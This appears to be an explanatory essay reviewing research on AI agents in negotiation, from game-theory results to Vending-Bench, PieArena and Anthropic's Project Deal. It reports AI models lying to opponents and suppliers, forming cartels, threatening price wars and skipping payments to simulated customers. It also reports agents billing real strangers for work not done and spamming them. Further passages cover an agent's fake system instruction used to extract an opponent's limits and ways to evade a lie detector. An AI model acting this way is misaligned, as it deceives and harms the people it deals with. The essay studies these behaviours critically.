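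Models that bargain for themselves can have the opposite bias. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, negotiate prices. A judge rated their credulity from 0 to 4, where 2 meant weighing the other side's claims critically. When only one side knew the other's price limit, the less-informed agents were mildly credulous, averaging between 2.25 and 2.69, even though their opponents often misled them. When both limits were secret, most models were more sceptical and scored below 2.

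A separate monitor can warn such an agent. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested one in negotiations over a used car. The seller was asking $12,600 and was told to hide that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace. A small model, Qwen3.5 2B, read the seller's private reasoning and messages, and alerted the buyer when it detected concealment.

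The alerts raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from about 8% to 41% when a 27-billion-parameter buyer faced a 235-billion-parameter seller. The researchers checked 60 alerts from several pairs of models and judged 50 of them (83%) correct. However, weaker buyers often ignored the alerts or failed to use them to get a fair price. A 2-billion-parameter buyer facing the large seller still made a deal more than half the time.

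This was a much easier test than Diplomacy because the monitor could read the sellers' thoughts, which a rival's agent would normally keep private. The sellers also had orders to conceal the fault, so deception was common and a warning was likely to be right. Coffey and colleagues did not measure how many deceptive messages the monitor missed.

### More honesty, or better lies

Detection did not discourage these sellers from lying. When the researchers told the large seller about the monitor, the number of alerts in 100 negotiations rose only slightly, from 103 to 109. Some sellers admitted the fault when they could not find another way to make a deal. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 41% to 56%, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time.

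In theory, detection can even increase lying. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) studies a speaker who can commit in advance to how often it will lie. Suppose England intends to support France on 30 turns out of 100, and France will rely on England's promises if at least half of them are true. England can also make false promises on 30 of the other 70 turns. If France gets a detector that catches one lie in four and never flags a true promise, England can make 40 false promises instead. The detector catches ten of them, so France is left with 30 true promises and 30 false ones, as before, and is no better off.

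Once the detector catches more than four in seven lies, England has no turns left on which to add more. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* finds a similar turning point in a different model. Improving a detector that catches few lies leads to more lying, partly because a lie that passes the test becomes more persuasive, while improving one that already catches many leads to less. CTRL-D catches about one lie in four, so improving it could lead to more lying.

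Other models suggest that detection can encourage honesty. *Lies and consequences* shows that even a small chance of detection can make complete honesty an equilibrium if the speaker and listener have partly shared interests, as allies in Diplomacy do. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) finds that aggressive detectors, which accept more false alarms to catch more lies, encourage more truthfulness than conservative ones. CTRL-D is a conservative detector. Punishment could also deter lies, but a detector's warning is weaker evidence of a lie than a visible breach.

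A player who knew how CTRL-D works could avoid detection by making fewer specific promises. For example, England could tell France that it values their friendship and is worried about Germany, without mentioning the Channel. CTRL-D would then have no orders to compare, but France might still move its fleet.

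## Bargaining when each side hides what a deal is worth

Diplomacy players hide their orders, but they all know what the others are trying to achieve. A house sale presents nearly the reverse difficulty. A court will enforce the signed contract, so neither side has to worry much about broken promises. But the buyer does not know the lowest price the seller would accept, and the seller does not know the highest price the buyer would pay.

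A negotiator can deceive the other side by misstating a limit ("I can't go above $300,000"), an alternative ("another buyer has offered more") or an interest ("we must move by June").

### Why some good deals fail

In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a sale in which an object is worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller. Each knows only their own value, and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise, there is no sale.

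If both wrote down their true values, they would make every worthwhile trade. But a buyer who writes slightly less than *v* pays less whenever the deal goes through, and loses only deals that were barely worth having. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than *c*. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, both prices follow straight lines:

$$\text{buyer's price} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad \text{seller's price} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

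Suppose the object is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller. The buyer offers 0.617, the seller asks for 0.517, and they trade at 0.567. If the object is worth only 0.6 to the buyer, the buyer offers 0.483, which is less than the seller asks, so they don't trade, even though any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

By these formulas, the two sides trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 28% do so. The trades they miss are the least valuable ones, so the loss is smaller than this suggests. With honest prices, the average gain would be 1/6. In the equilibrium it is

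$$\int_{1/4}^{1} x(1-x)\,dx = \frac{9}{64}$$

Here *x* is the gain from a trade, and 1 − *x* appears because small gains are more common than large ones. The result is about 84% of 1/6.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved, also in 1983, that changing the rules cannot fully solve the problem. Their theorem applies when a buyer and seller have independent private values and a trade may or may not be worthwhile. If both are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money, no procedure can guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade and no others.

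The difficulty is that giving both sides a reason to be honest can require a subsidy. For example, the buyer could pay the value the seller reports, while the seller receives the value the buyer reports. Neither could then get a better price by lying. But if the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.8, so someone else has to supply the remaining 0.4. The subsidy would average 1/6, as much as the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every procedure that makes all the worthwhile trades needs outside money.

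More skilful negotiators cannot avoid this result, because the theorem already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. It also covers every procedure, including long conversations. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, 84% is the most that any rules can achieve among people who misreport their values whenever it benefits them. Two honest negotiators could do better, which may be why people who could talk exceeded the theoretical maximum in the experiment by Valley and colleagues.

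### Pretending to want the books

When a deal covers several items, negotiators can also hide which ones they care about. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained some of the first neural networks to bargain in ordinary English. Two players had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each player, but neither could see how the other valued each item. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

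The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so they tried two improvements. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised against a fixed copy of the imitator. The other was planning, in which the agent considered ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result. The table shows how the agents did against people who thought they were bargaining with another person.

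| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals reached | Agent's score when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| With practice | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The agent with both improvements was the only one to outscore its human partners, but it earned slightly less than the simple imitator because people often walked away with nothing rather than make a deal with such a stubborn opponent. It had practised against a partner that usually gave in, and it tended to repeat the same demand in new words.

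Lewis and colleagues also report that their agents learned to deceive, by showing interest in an item that was worthless to them and later giving it up as a concession. In their example, only the two hats had any value to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person accepted, and the agent got all 10 of its points.

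The agent's request for the books could have misled the person, but the agent said nothing false about their value. The person said that the ball was "not going to give me anything", although it was worth 2 points to them. The agent with planning chose messages for their likely effect on its score, so it was not just repeating a copied habit. But asking for everything is also a sensible opening for an agent that doesn't know what its partner wants, so the example does not show that the agent meant to create a false belief.

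### Language models against business students

Modern language models can bargain without special training. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them, all from 2025, on cases from a university negotiation course. In two cases, the parties negotiate only a price, in one for removing storm debris and in the other for a small property. Two more are job offers with six or seven issues, such as salary, location and starting date. In the last, an inventor licenses a compound to a firm that is less optimistic about getting it approved, so both can gain from a bonus paid only after approval.

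The researchers measured each side's gain over what it would get by walking away. They collected 167 sessions with students and more than 25,000 negotiations between models. In some of the model negotiations, they added prompts that helped the models track the other side's priorities and plan their next offer.

In the six-issue job case, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the greatest possible joint gain. Pairs of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, and pairs of Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Six models did significantly worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0%, but none did with the extra prompts. The models were bargaining with copies of themselves, though, which may make it easier to find a good exchange.

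Students bargained directly with GPT-5 in two other cases:

| | Property price | Job offer with seven issues |
|---|---|---|
| Deals analysed | 68 | 40 |
| GPT-5's average share of the gain | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Students' average share | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| 95% confidence interval for students' share | 35.5% to 44.2% | 44.5% to 62.9% |

In the property case, the two sides had $200,000 to divide, and the Nash bargaining solution would give each half. GPT-5 took about $20,000 more than its half on average. But GPT-5 always bought and the students always sold, so the result cannot separate GPT-5's skill from any advantage of being the buyer.

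The job case was fairer, because students played both roles. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had the extra prompts. Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that the trained students did not reliably beat GPT-5, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a large advantage for either side.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found a different weakness when it compared four language models with human negotiators. People adapted to their situation, while the models tended to start from one extreme of the range in which a deal was possible, whether their position was strong or weak.

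### Lies, sums and reputations

Zhu and colleagues also examined how the models behaved when they negotiated with one another. A language model read each side's private instructions and counted false factual claims. A second judge rated each negotiator's reputation, meaning how suitable it seemed for repeat business. The researchers also checked whether each model correctly calculated what the final deal was worth to it. These are the results for eight of the models without the extra prompts:

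| Model | Share of the gain | Lies per 100 messages | Correct calculations | Reputation out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 23 | 99.6% | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 40 | 94.6% | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 27 | 83.0% | 63 |
| Grok 4 | 52% | 11 | 93.5% | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 34 | 100% | 64 |
| Grok 3 | 50% | 16 | 15.3% | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 33 | 5.4% | 63 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 45% | 6 | 80.6% | 56 |

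Of these eight models, Grok 3 Mini lied least but had the worst reputation, while GPT-5.2 lied often and had the best. The reputation judge was given the conversation but not the private instructions, so its scores measure how trustworthy a negotiator seemed. Like a real business partner, it could not tell that a plausible statement about a budget was false.

Lying brought very little advantage. In the cases with several issues, Zhu and colleagues estimate that agents that told one more lie per message than their opponent tended to get a share 3.2 percentage points larger. Even the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 3 Mini was less than half a lie per message in those cases, which would correspond to about 1.4 points. The estimate leaves out negotiations that ended without a deal, so it would miss any deals that lying ruined.

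Calculation errors did not clearly affect how much of the gain each side got either. GPT-4.1 almost never worked out the correct value of a deal but still got nearly half the gain. It may have judged individual offers well enough without getting the total right. The errors would still matter to someone relying on an agent to report what it has agreed to.

Many models lied more when only a price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 23 lies per 100 messages in the cases with several issues and 50 in the debris case. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price bargaining leaves little to discuss except costs and budgets that the other side cannot check. But Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 48 to 24.

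### Warmth and toughness

Lewis and colleagues' toughest agent made better deals but fewer of them. The same pattern appeared on a much larger scale in a competition run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for 451 AI agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents bargained over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair.

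GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (such as friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (such as firmness and pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. The researchers then compared these ratings with the results.

Across all the negotiations, warmer agents gained more for themselves, both in the contract cases (*p* < 0.001) and in the price cases (*p* = 0.012), because they reached more deals. In contract negotiations that ended in a deal, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones. Partners rated the experience more highly when they negotiated with warmer agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their negotiations were longer and failed more often.

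With so many negotiations, even a small effect can have a very low *p*-value. The researchers also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways. All the agents used the same model, and another model might respond less to warmth.

Agents could also use warmth for selfish ends. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to build rapport above all and then use everything it had learned to get as much as it could. It did well for itself and for its partners. Another agent, The Art of the Deal, was instructed to win by ruthless tactics and did badly because other agents kept walking away.

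The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared notes before each negotiation on its priorities, its walk-away point and what the other side might want. It also had safeguards against revealing them. Vaccaro and colleagues report that it reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for its partners' satisfaction.

Another agent, Inject+Voss, tried to trick its opponents into revealing how far they would go, which bargainers normally keep secret. According to MIT Sloan, it sent a fake system instruction asking the opponent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". It then rejected anything worse than what the opponent had revealed. Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent, but its partners' ratings put it in the bottom 4%.

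If the trick works, one side's value is no longer hidden. A buyer who knows the seller's true limit can offer just above it. The buyer then need not lose any worthwhile deal, but also gets almost all of the gain.

### Bluffing with face-down money

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tests bluffing without conversation, using a benchmark adapted from a German card game in which players collect sets of four animals. A player's final score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of sets. Three sets worth a total of 1,250 therefore score 3,750, which beats the 3,600 scored by two sets worth a total of 1,800.

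Players buy animals at auction or challenge an opponent who has the same kind of animal. To make a challenge, a player offers money cards face down. The opponent can accept them without looking and hand over the contested animals, or make a face-down counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the players swap the money and the higher offer wins. Some money cards are worth nothing, so three cards could be worth 150 coins or none. Everyone's animals are visible, so players can estimate what an animal is worth to a rival, but they cannot see how much money the rival has or is offering.

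Seven low-cost language models and three simple rule-based programs played 242 four-player games. The table covers the 98 games that Müller and Müller used for their main ranking.

| Player | Games won | Offers that were pure bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.9% | 8.8% |
| TrackerAgent (rule-based) | 53.6% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.7% | 15.7% |

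The two most successful language models bluffed least, but TrackerAgent bluffed more than any language model and finished second in the ranking. Whom an agent bluffs seems to matter more than how often it bluffs. Gemini 3 Flash offered nothing to opponents who had no money and more than 500 coins to rich ones competing for valuable animals. Bluffing a penniless opponent with an offer of zero is safe because the opponent can only offer zero too, and the challenger wins after three ties.

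TrackerAgent remembers every card and payment it has seen, and it never accepted a face-down offer. Weaker models made more basic mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite started a challenge when it had no money and its opponent could win with 10 coins. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 when nobody else was bidding, though it may have expected a rival to join.

Müller and Müller limited the models' reasoning and did not test the strongest models. The rule-based programs also received exact data, while the models had to keep track of the game from written descriptions. The results show that these cheap models often managed money badly, which is a different problem from being unable to bluff.

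### When a bluff about a limit is a lie

A player who puts down a worthless card face down has not lied, because the player has made no claim about its value and everyone knows that such cards exist. A buyer who offers $9,500 but would pay $17,000 has not lied either, because the buyer has stated only what they will pay now. The same is true of the prices in Chatterjee and Samuelson's example.

A statement about the limit itself is harder to classify, because people dispute whether a speaker who misstates it expects the other side to believe the claim. In one of the debris cases, o4-mini-high played a homeowner with a budget of $17,000 and said of an offer of about $9,500, "That's truly my max." Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the contractor, called $8,875 its "absolute bottom line" when it would have accepted $7,000. Both models had their real limits in their instructions, and Zhu and colleagues'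 judge counted both statements as lies.

People who defend these bluffs say that experienced negotiators don't take them literally. Such negotiators hear "my max" as "I'm not offering more yet", and a contractor who exaggerates in the same way can hardly complain. Neither side has a right to know the other's limit, but refusing to answer a direct question about it may reveal it. A negotiator who tells the truth when others bluff is also at a disadvantage, because the other side will assume the real limit is further away.

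The main objection is that a bluff helps only if it changes what the other side believes. The homeowner's claim can work because some people who say "that's my max" mean it, and the bluffer takes advantage of their credibility. The homeowner could have protected the secret honestly by saying, "I'd like to pay $9,500," or by declining to discuss the budget. The two sides also often have unequal expectations, as when a professional buyer knows the convention and a first-time seller may not.

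The defence is therefore convincing for a false claim about the speaker's own limit only when both sides know the convention. Otherwise, the claim is a lie in the ordinary sense. Even when both sides know the convention, it does not excuse inventing facts about the world. In a job case, Gemini 3 Pro played a recruiter and told the candidate that the company's lawyers prohibited a temporary assignment in another city, although its instructions allowed the assignment. A candidate would have no reason to treat this as routine haggling, and might give up something the company was willing to grant.

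PieArena's lie rates combine false claims about a model's bottom line with invented facts and false statements about the rules. A model with 30 lies per 100 messages might mostly be exaggerating its bottom line or mostly inventing legal obstacles. The judge had to categorize each lie, so a separate rate for each category would show which models lie about more than their bottom line.

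## Whether results from games carry over to real negotiation

People already cite games as evidence of how AI will behave outside them. ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, which invites readers to design better tests of AI advice to governments, mentions that Claude often chose peace over victory when language models played Diplomacy. A government could learn something from this only if behaviour in the game predicts behaviour elsewhere. The argument that it does runs as follows:

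1. The game demands the same skills as real negotiation.
2. Agents treat the game as they would treat a real task.
3. The game rewards and punishes the same conduct as real life does.
4. So an agent will behave in real negotiations much as it does in the game.

How closely a game must resemble real negotiation depends on the claim it is used to support. A game can show that a model is able to plan a deception, as Blood on the Clocktower did, even if the model knows that nobody will be hurt. To predict whether the same model would deceive a customer, researchers also need a game that the model takes seriously and that presents temptations similar to those it would face with the customer.

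### How Diplomacy differs from a sale

In Diplomacy, whatever one player gains, the others lose, whereas most business deals create something to share. If a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $60, any price in between leaves both better off, by $20 in total. A negotiator who treats the sale as a contest can lose the whole $20 by pushing too hard. Lewis and colleagues' most stubborn agent often lost deals this way when bargaining over books and hats. Diplomacy rewards players for choosing allies well and leaving them at the right moment, skills that are of little use in a simple sale.

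Diplomacy players also know what counts as winning for every other player. Cicero could therefore judge a promise by estimating what the speaker would gain from breaking it. It would need another method for a house seller if it didn't know whether they were desperate to move or happy to wait.

The penalties differ too. A court can enforce a contract, and a false statement that persuades someone to sign one may be fraud. A bad reputation can follow a business for years, whereas the players in Cicero's league could not see one another's usernames.

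Partners in real negotiations are also more varied. Language models in these experiments mostly bargain with a handful of other models, often copies of themselves. DORA's results suggest this could be a problem, since even two versions of that program each did very badly when playing among copies of the other, and people differ from one another far more than those versions did.

Some real agreements resemble the promises in Diplomacy. Courts will not enforce a price-fixing deal between competitors because it is illegal, so the members of a cartel have to rely on one another's word. Governments, too, often have no court that could enforce a treaty against another state.

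### Price floors between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has watched models form cartels in a simulation. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Andon tells the model in the prompt that only its final bank balance counts. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but Andon scores each one separately.

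In July 2026, Andon reported on six Arena games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, the models knew that their rivals were AIs but not which ones. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell bottled drinks, which cost them $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

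The agreement was weak because a seller could profit by undercutting it, even if the others soon matched the lower price. Suppose the same number of customers come each day, buy from the cheapest machine and divide equally when prices are the same. While all three sellers respect the floor, they share 65 cents per customer, or about 21.7 cents each. A seller who charges $2.14 gets every customer and earns 64 cents from each. If the others match that price a day later, all three earn about 21.3 cents per customer, a third of a cent less than before. The seller who cut first would take 127 days to lose what it gained on the first day. Only a harsher response, such as a long price war, would make the floor worth keeping. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is neither self-committing nor self-signalling.

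TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. It does not report how many truces each model made, so these counts are hard to interpret. A fair count should also separate the first breach from the response to it, since Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 after GPT-5.6 Sol had already broken their agreement. The truces were also price-fixing deals, so customers benefit when a model breaks one.

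Besides breaking truces, Opus 5 proposed price-fixing schemes even after it had once recognised that such schemes could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against them. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 also started selling goods wholesale and offered rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted. It threatened those who refused with a price war.

The simulated management answered every complaint with the same automatic reply and never intervened. A real cartel would risk prosecution, and a real shop that ignored complaints could lose customers or end up in court. Opus 5 seems to have noticed the difference, reasoning in one game that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. The scoring gave models an incentive to neglect customers, but they could win without doing so. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over the six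 games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

### How much changes from one model to the next

Andon Labs has run the same simulation on many models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) gives clear examples from Claude Opus 5.5. In one run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The second supplier matched the invented price.

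The table covers six models. The entries for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

| Model | Price-fixing with rivals | Dealings with suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less than earlier Claude models | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | The only one of three models to start it | Invented a competing quote |
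| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined it in all six games | Invented competing quotes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected it about 30 times | Invented past prices |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied about a competing quote |

In these results, Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels but lied to suppliers about prices, while GPT-5.6 Sol joined cartels but did not lie about prices. A researcher who measured only one of these behaviors would have misjudged both models. The results also become outdated quickly, since Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 within a few months in 2026. Some of the variation may come from the opponents, because each group of models faced different rivals and a cartel needs willing members. But a lack of partners cannot explain why Opus 5.5 rejected cartels so often in its own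 reasoning.

### When the customers are simulated

Models may behave worse in a simulation because they know nobody will suffer. According to slides from a talk by Andon (AI Engineer, 2026), models act differently in simulation. In the slides' example, Fable 5 cited the fact that its customers were simulated as a reason to skip a payment.

Misconduct in simulations can also understate the real risk. A model may cheat more if it thinks it is playing a harmless game, or less if it suspects a test of its honesty. A researcher who sees only the final behaviour cannot tell which effect to correct for.

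According to Inc. Russia, Andon's researchers acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation, and regard the results as individual observations, too few to compare the models' reliability with confidence. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, still takes the results seriously. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has shown that current models do. Fable 5's remark suggests that a model can at least draw the distinction, but it might do so wrongly. A model that mistook a real customer for a simulated one would have the same excuse for not paying.

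### A market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on something much closer to ordinary bargaining. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in natural language, without consulting anyone.

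The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Only one market was real, and it used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

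The stronger model got better prices:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Opus selling instead of Haiku, same item | $2.68 more |
| Opus buying instead of Haiku, same item | $2.45 less |
| Deals completed per person with Opus | About two more |
| Chance that an item sold with Opus | 7 points higher, not statistically significant |

The average item sold for $20.05, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer or seller about an eighth of the price. In one case, the same person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku as the selling agent and $65 with Opus. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the two advantages would almost cancel out, and the average price would rise by only an estimated 23 cents. Most of the price benefit comes from having a better agent than the other side, so people may feel they have to pay for one just to keep up.

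Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when Opus was on both sides. That gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimate, probably because the two averages cover different items. The $2.45 estimate is the better guide, but the agents still chose which deals to pursue, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

The employees did not clearly notice the difference. They rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked what they bought and sold with Opus higher, and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so some of them may have noticed it. A person with a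 weak agent also can't easily find out what a better one would have obtained.

Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also started by asking for about $26 more. After adjusting for this, the researchers put the advantage at about $1, which could easily be luck. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. In the MIT competition, by contrast, dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal. That competition had far more negotiations, which made smaller effects easier to detect. Its participants also wrote detailed strategies for their agents, while the employees in Anthropic's experiment had only given brief wishes in an interview.

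Project Deal supports a modest version of the argument from games. Stronger models usually did better in PieArena's negotiation cases, and they also usually did better in Project Deal, where the goods were people's own belongings. But no goods changed hands in the two markets that mixed stronger and weaker models. The agents had much the same instructions in all four markets, so the experiment does not show whether knowing which market was real would have changed their behavior.

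The market was also friendlier than most. The participants were colleagues who would meet to hand over their things, and one told Claude that it was important to seem nice. Anthropic says it did not try to make the market especially competitive. It does not report how many false claims its agents made, so their honesty cannot be compared with PieArena's lie rates.

The agents sometimes role-played even when the negotiation was real. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects Claude was acting like a person on the internet instead of an AI representing one. Role-play is therefore not a sure sign that a model is treating the situation as a game.

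### Real money and real strangers

Agents have also run businesses on their own with real money, and some treated strangers badly. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models ran for 72 hours, each with $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it billed strangers more than $12,000 in total for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam.

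The test shows that models can mislead people outside a simulation, but not that a simulation would have predicted which models would. The instruction was also much like Andon's, with profit as the only goal.

Agents have made the opposite mistake with real customers too. Andon put a Claude agent in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's office, where employees talked it into steep discounts and it lost money, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Claude also ran a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost heavily, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Later Claude models drove much harder bargains in the simulation. The models may have improved, but simulated customers also probably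 try fewer tricks than journalists do.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and run them with real money. In the first test, which began on 30 November 2026, three models launched five businesses each and had 77 hours to make a profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. This excluded much of what Bottleneck Labs had seen. The last two averages in the table are calculated from the losses Andon lists for each business.

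| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had turned $500 into an average of $15,515 in Andon's simulation. The comparison is rough, since the simulation lasts a year and provides a working vending machine in a good location, while most new businesses lose money in their first three days. Still, a high score in the simulation evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can find real customers.

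### Advice for heads of government

ChinaTalk reports that political leaders already use language models. Sweden's prime minister asks them for second opinions on policy, and Germany's chancellor tries them out on draft laws. The US Secretary of War has told the department's staff they are "highly encouraged" to use them. In these examples, general-purpose models advise people or help them with their work, and none negotiates with another government.

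An AI adviser can do harm without breaking a promise, for example by misjudging what the other side wants or making a risky threat sound safe. The closest experiment in Diplomacy tested Pholus, an adviser based on Cicero, and players mostly did not accept its suggestions. A study of AI advice to diplomats would likewise have to measure what they do with the advice as well as its quality.

ChinaTalk argues that nobody has a good way to evaluate models on the highest-stakes decisions, such as whether to escalate a conflict or what to prioritize in a peace deal for Ukraine. An office worker can learn where a model is unreliable by using it on small tasks, but a president makes few high-stakes decisions and can't repeat them. ChinaTalk therefore offered $25,000 for test designs and asked for working material as well as ideas.

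In a test by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, models choose between fixed answers in 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Qwen2 72B was significantly more inclined to escalate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. But all three models are now old, and a multiple-choice question cannot show how a model responds when the other side rejects its offer. A 2024 Stanford study compared models with human players in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The models were often more aggressive than the humans, and became more so when the researchers had them simulate more discussion among the players.

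Historical cases have a known outcome, but it is usually in the models' training data. In WarAgent, researchers removed Austria-Hungary's declaration of war from the events of 1914, and some version of the First World War still broke out in every run. The war may have been hard to avoid, or the model may have been repeating the history it was trained on. ChinaTalk suggests replaying the Cuban missile crisis but admits that this would have the same problem.

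The game Diplomacy resembles relations between states in that governments plan in secret and often cannot force one another to keep promises. But a government can also share gains with a rival through trade or arms control, send inspectors to verify a rival's claims, and expect to face the same neighbours for decades. It may also have to win over its own parliament or public. Performing well in Diplomacy does not show that a model can handle these aspects of real negotiation.

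### Stable tendencies or responses to a prompt

Games let researchers find trouble early and cheaply. Running GPT-6 Sol through a simulated year of Vending-Bench costs about $104. Bottleneck Labs spent around $2,800 running its seven agents for three days, and the agents sent invoices and spam to real people.

The best evidence that games reveal something about the models themselves is that different models behave differently in the same game. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol competed for the same goal at the same location, yet one paid about 77 times as much in refunds as the other. Behavior also differed between successive Claude models, so their training must have made a difference, even if the next release soon changed the result.

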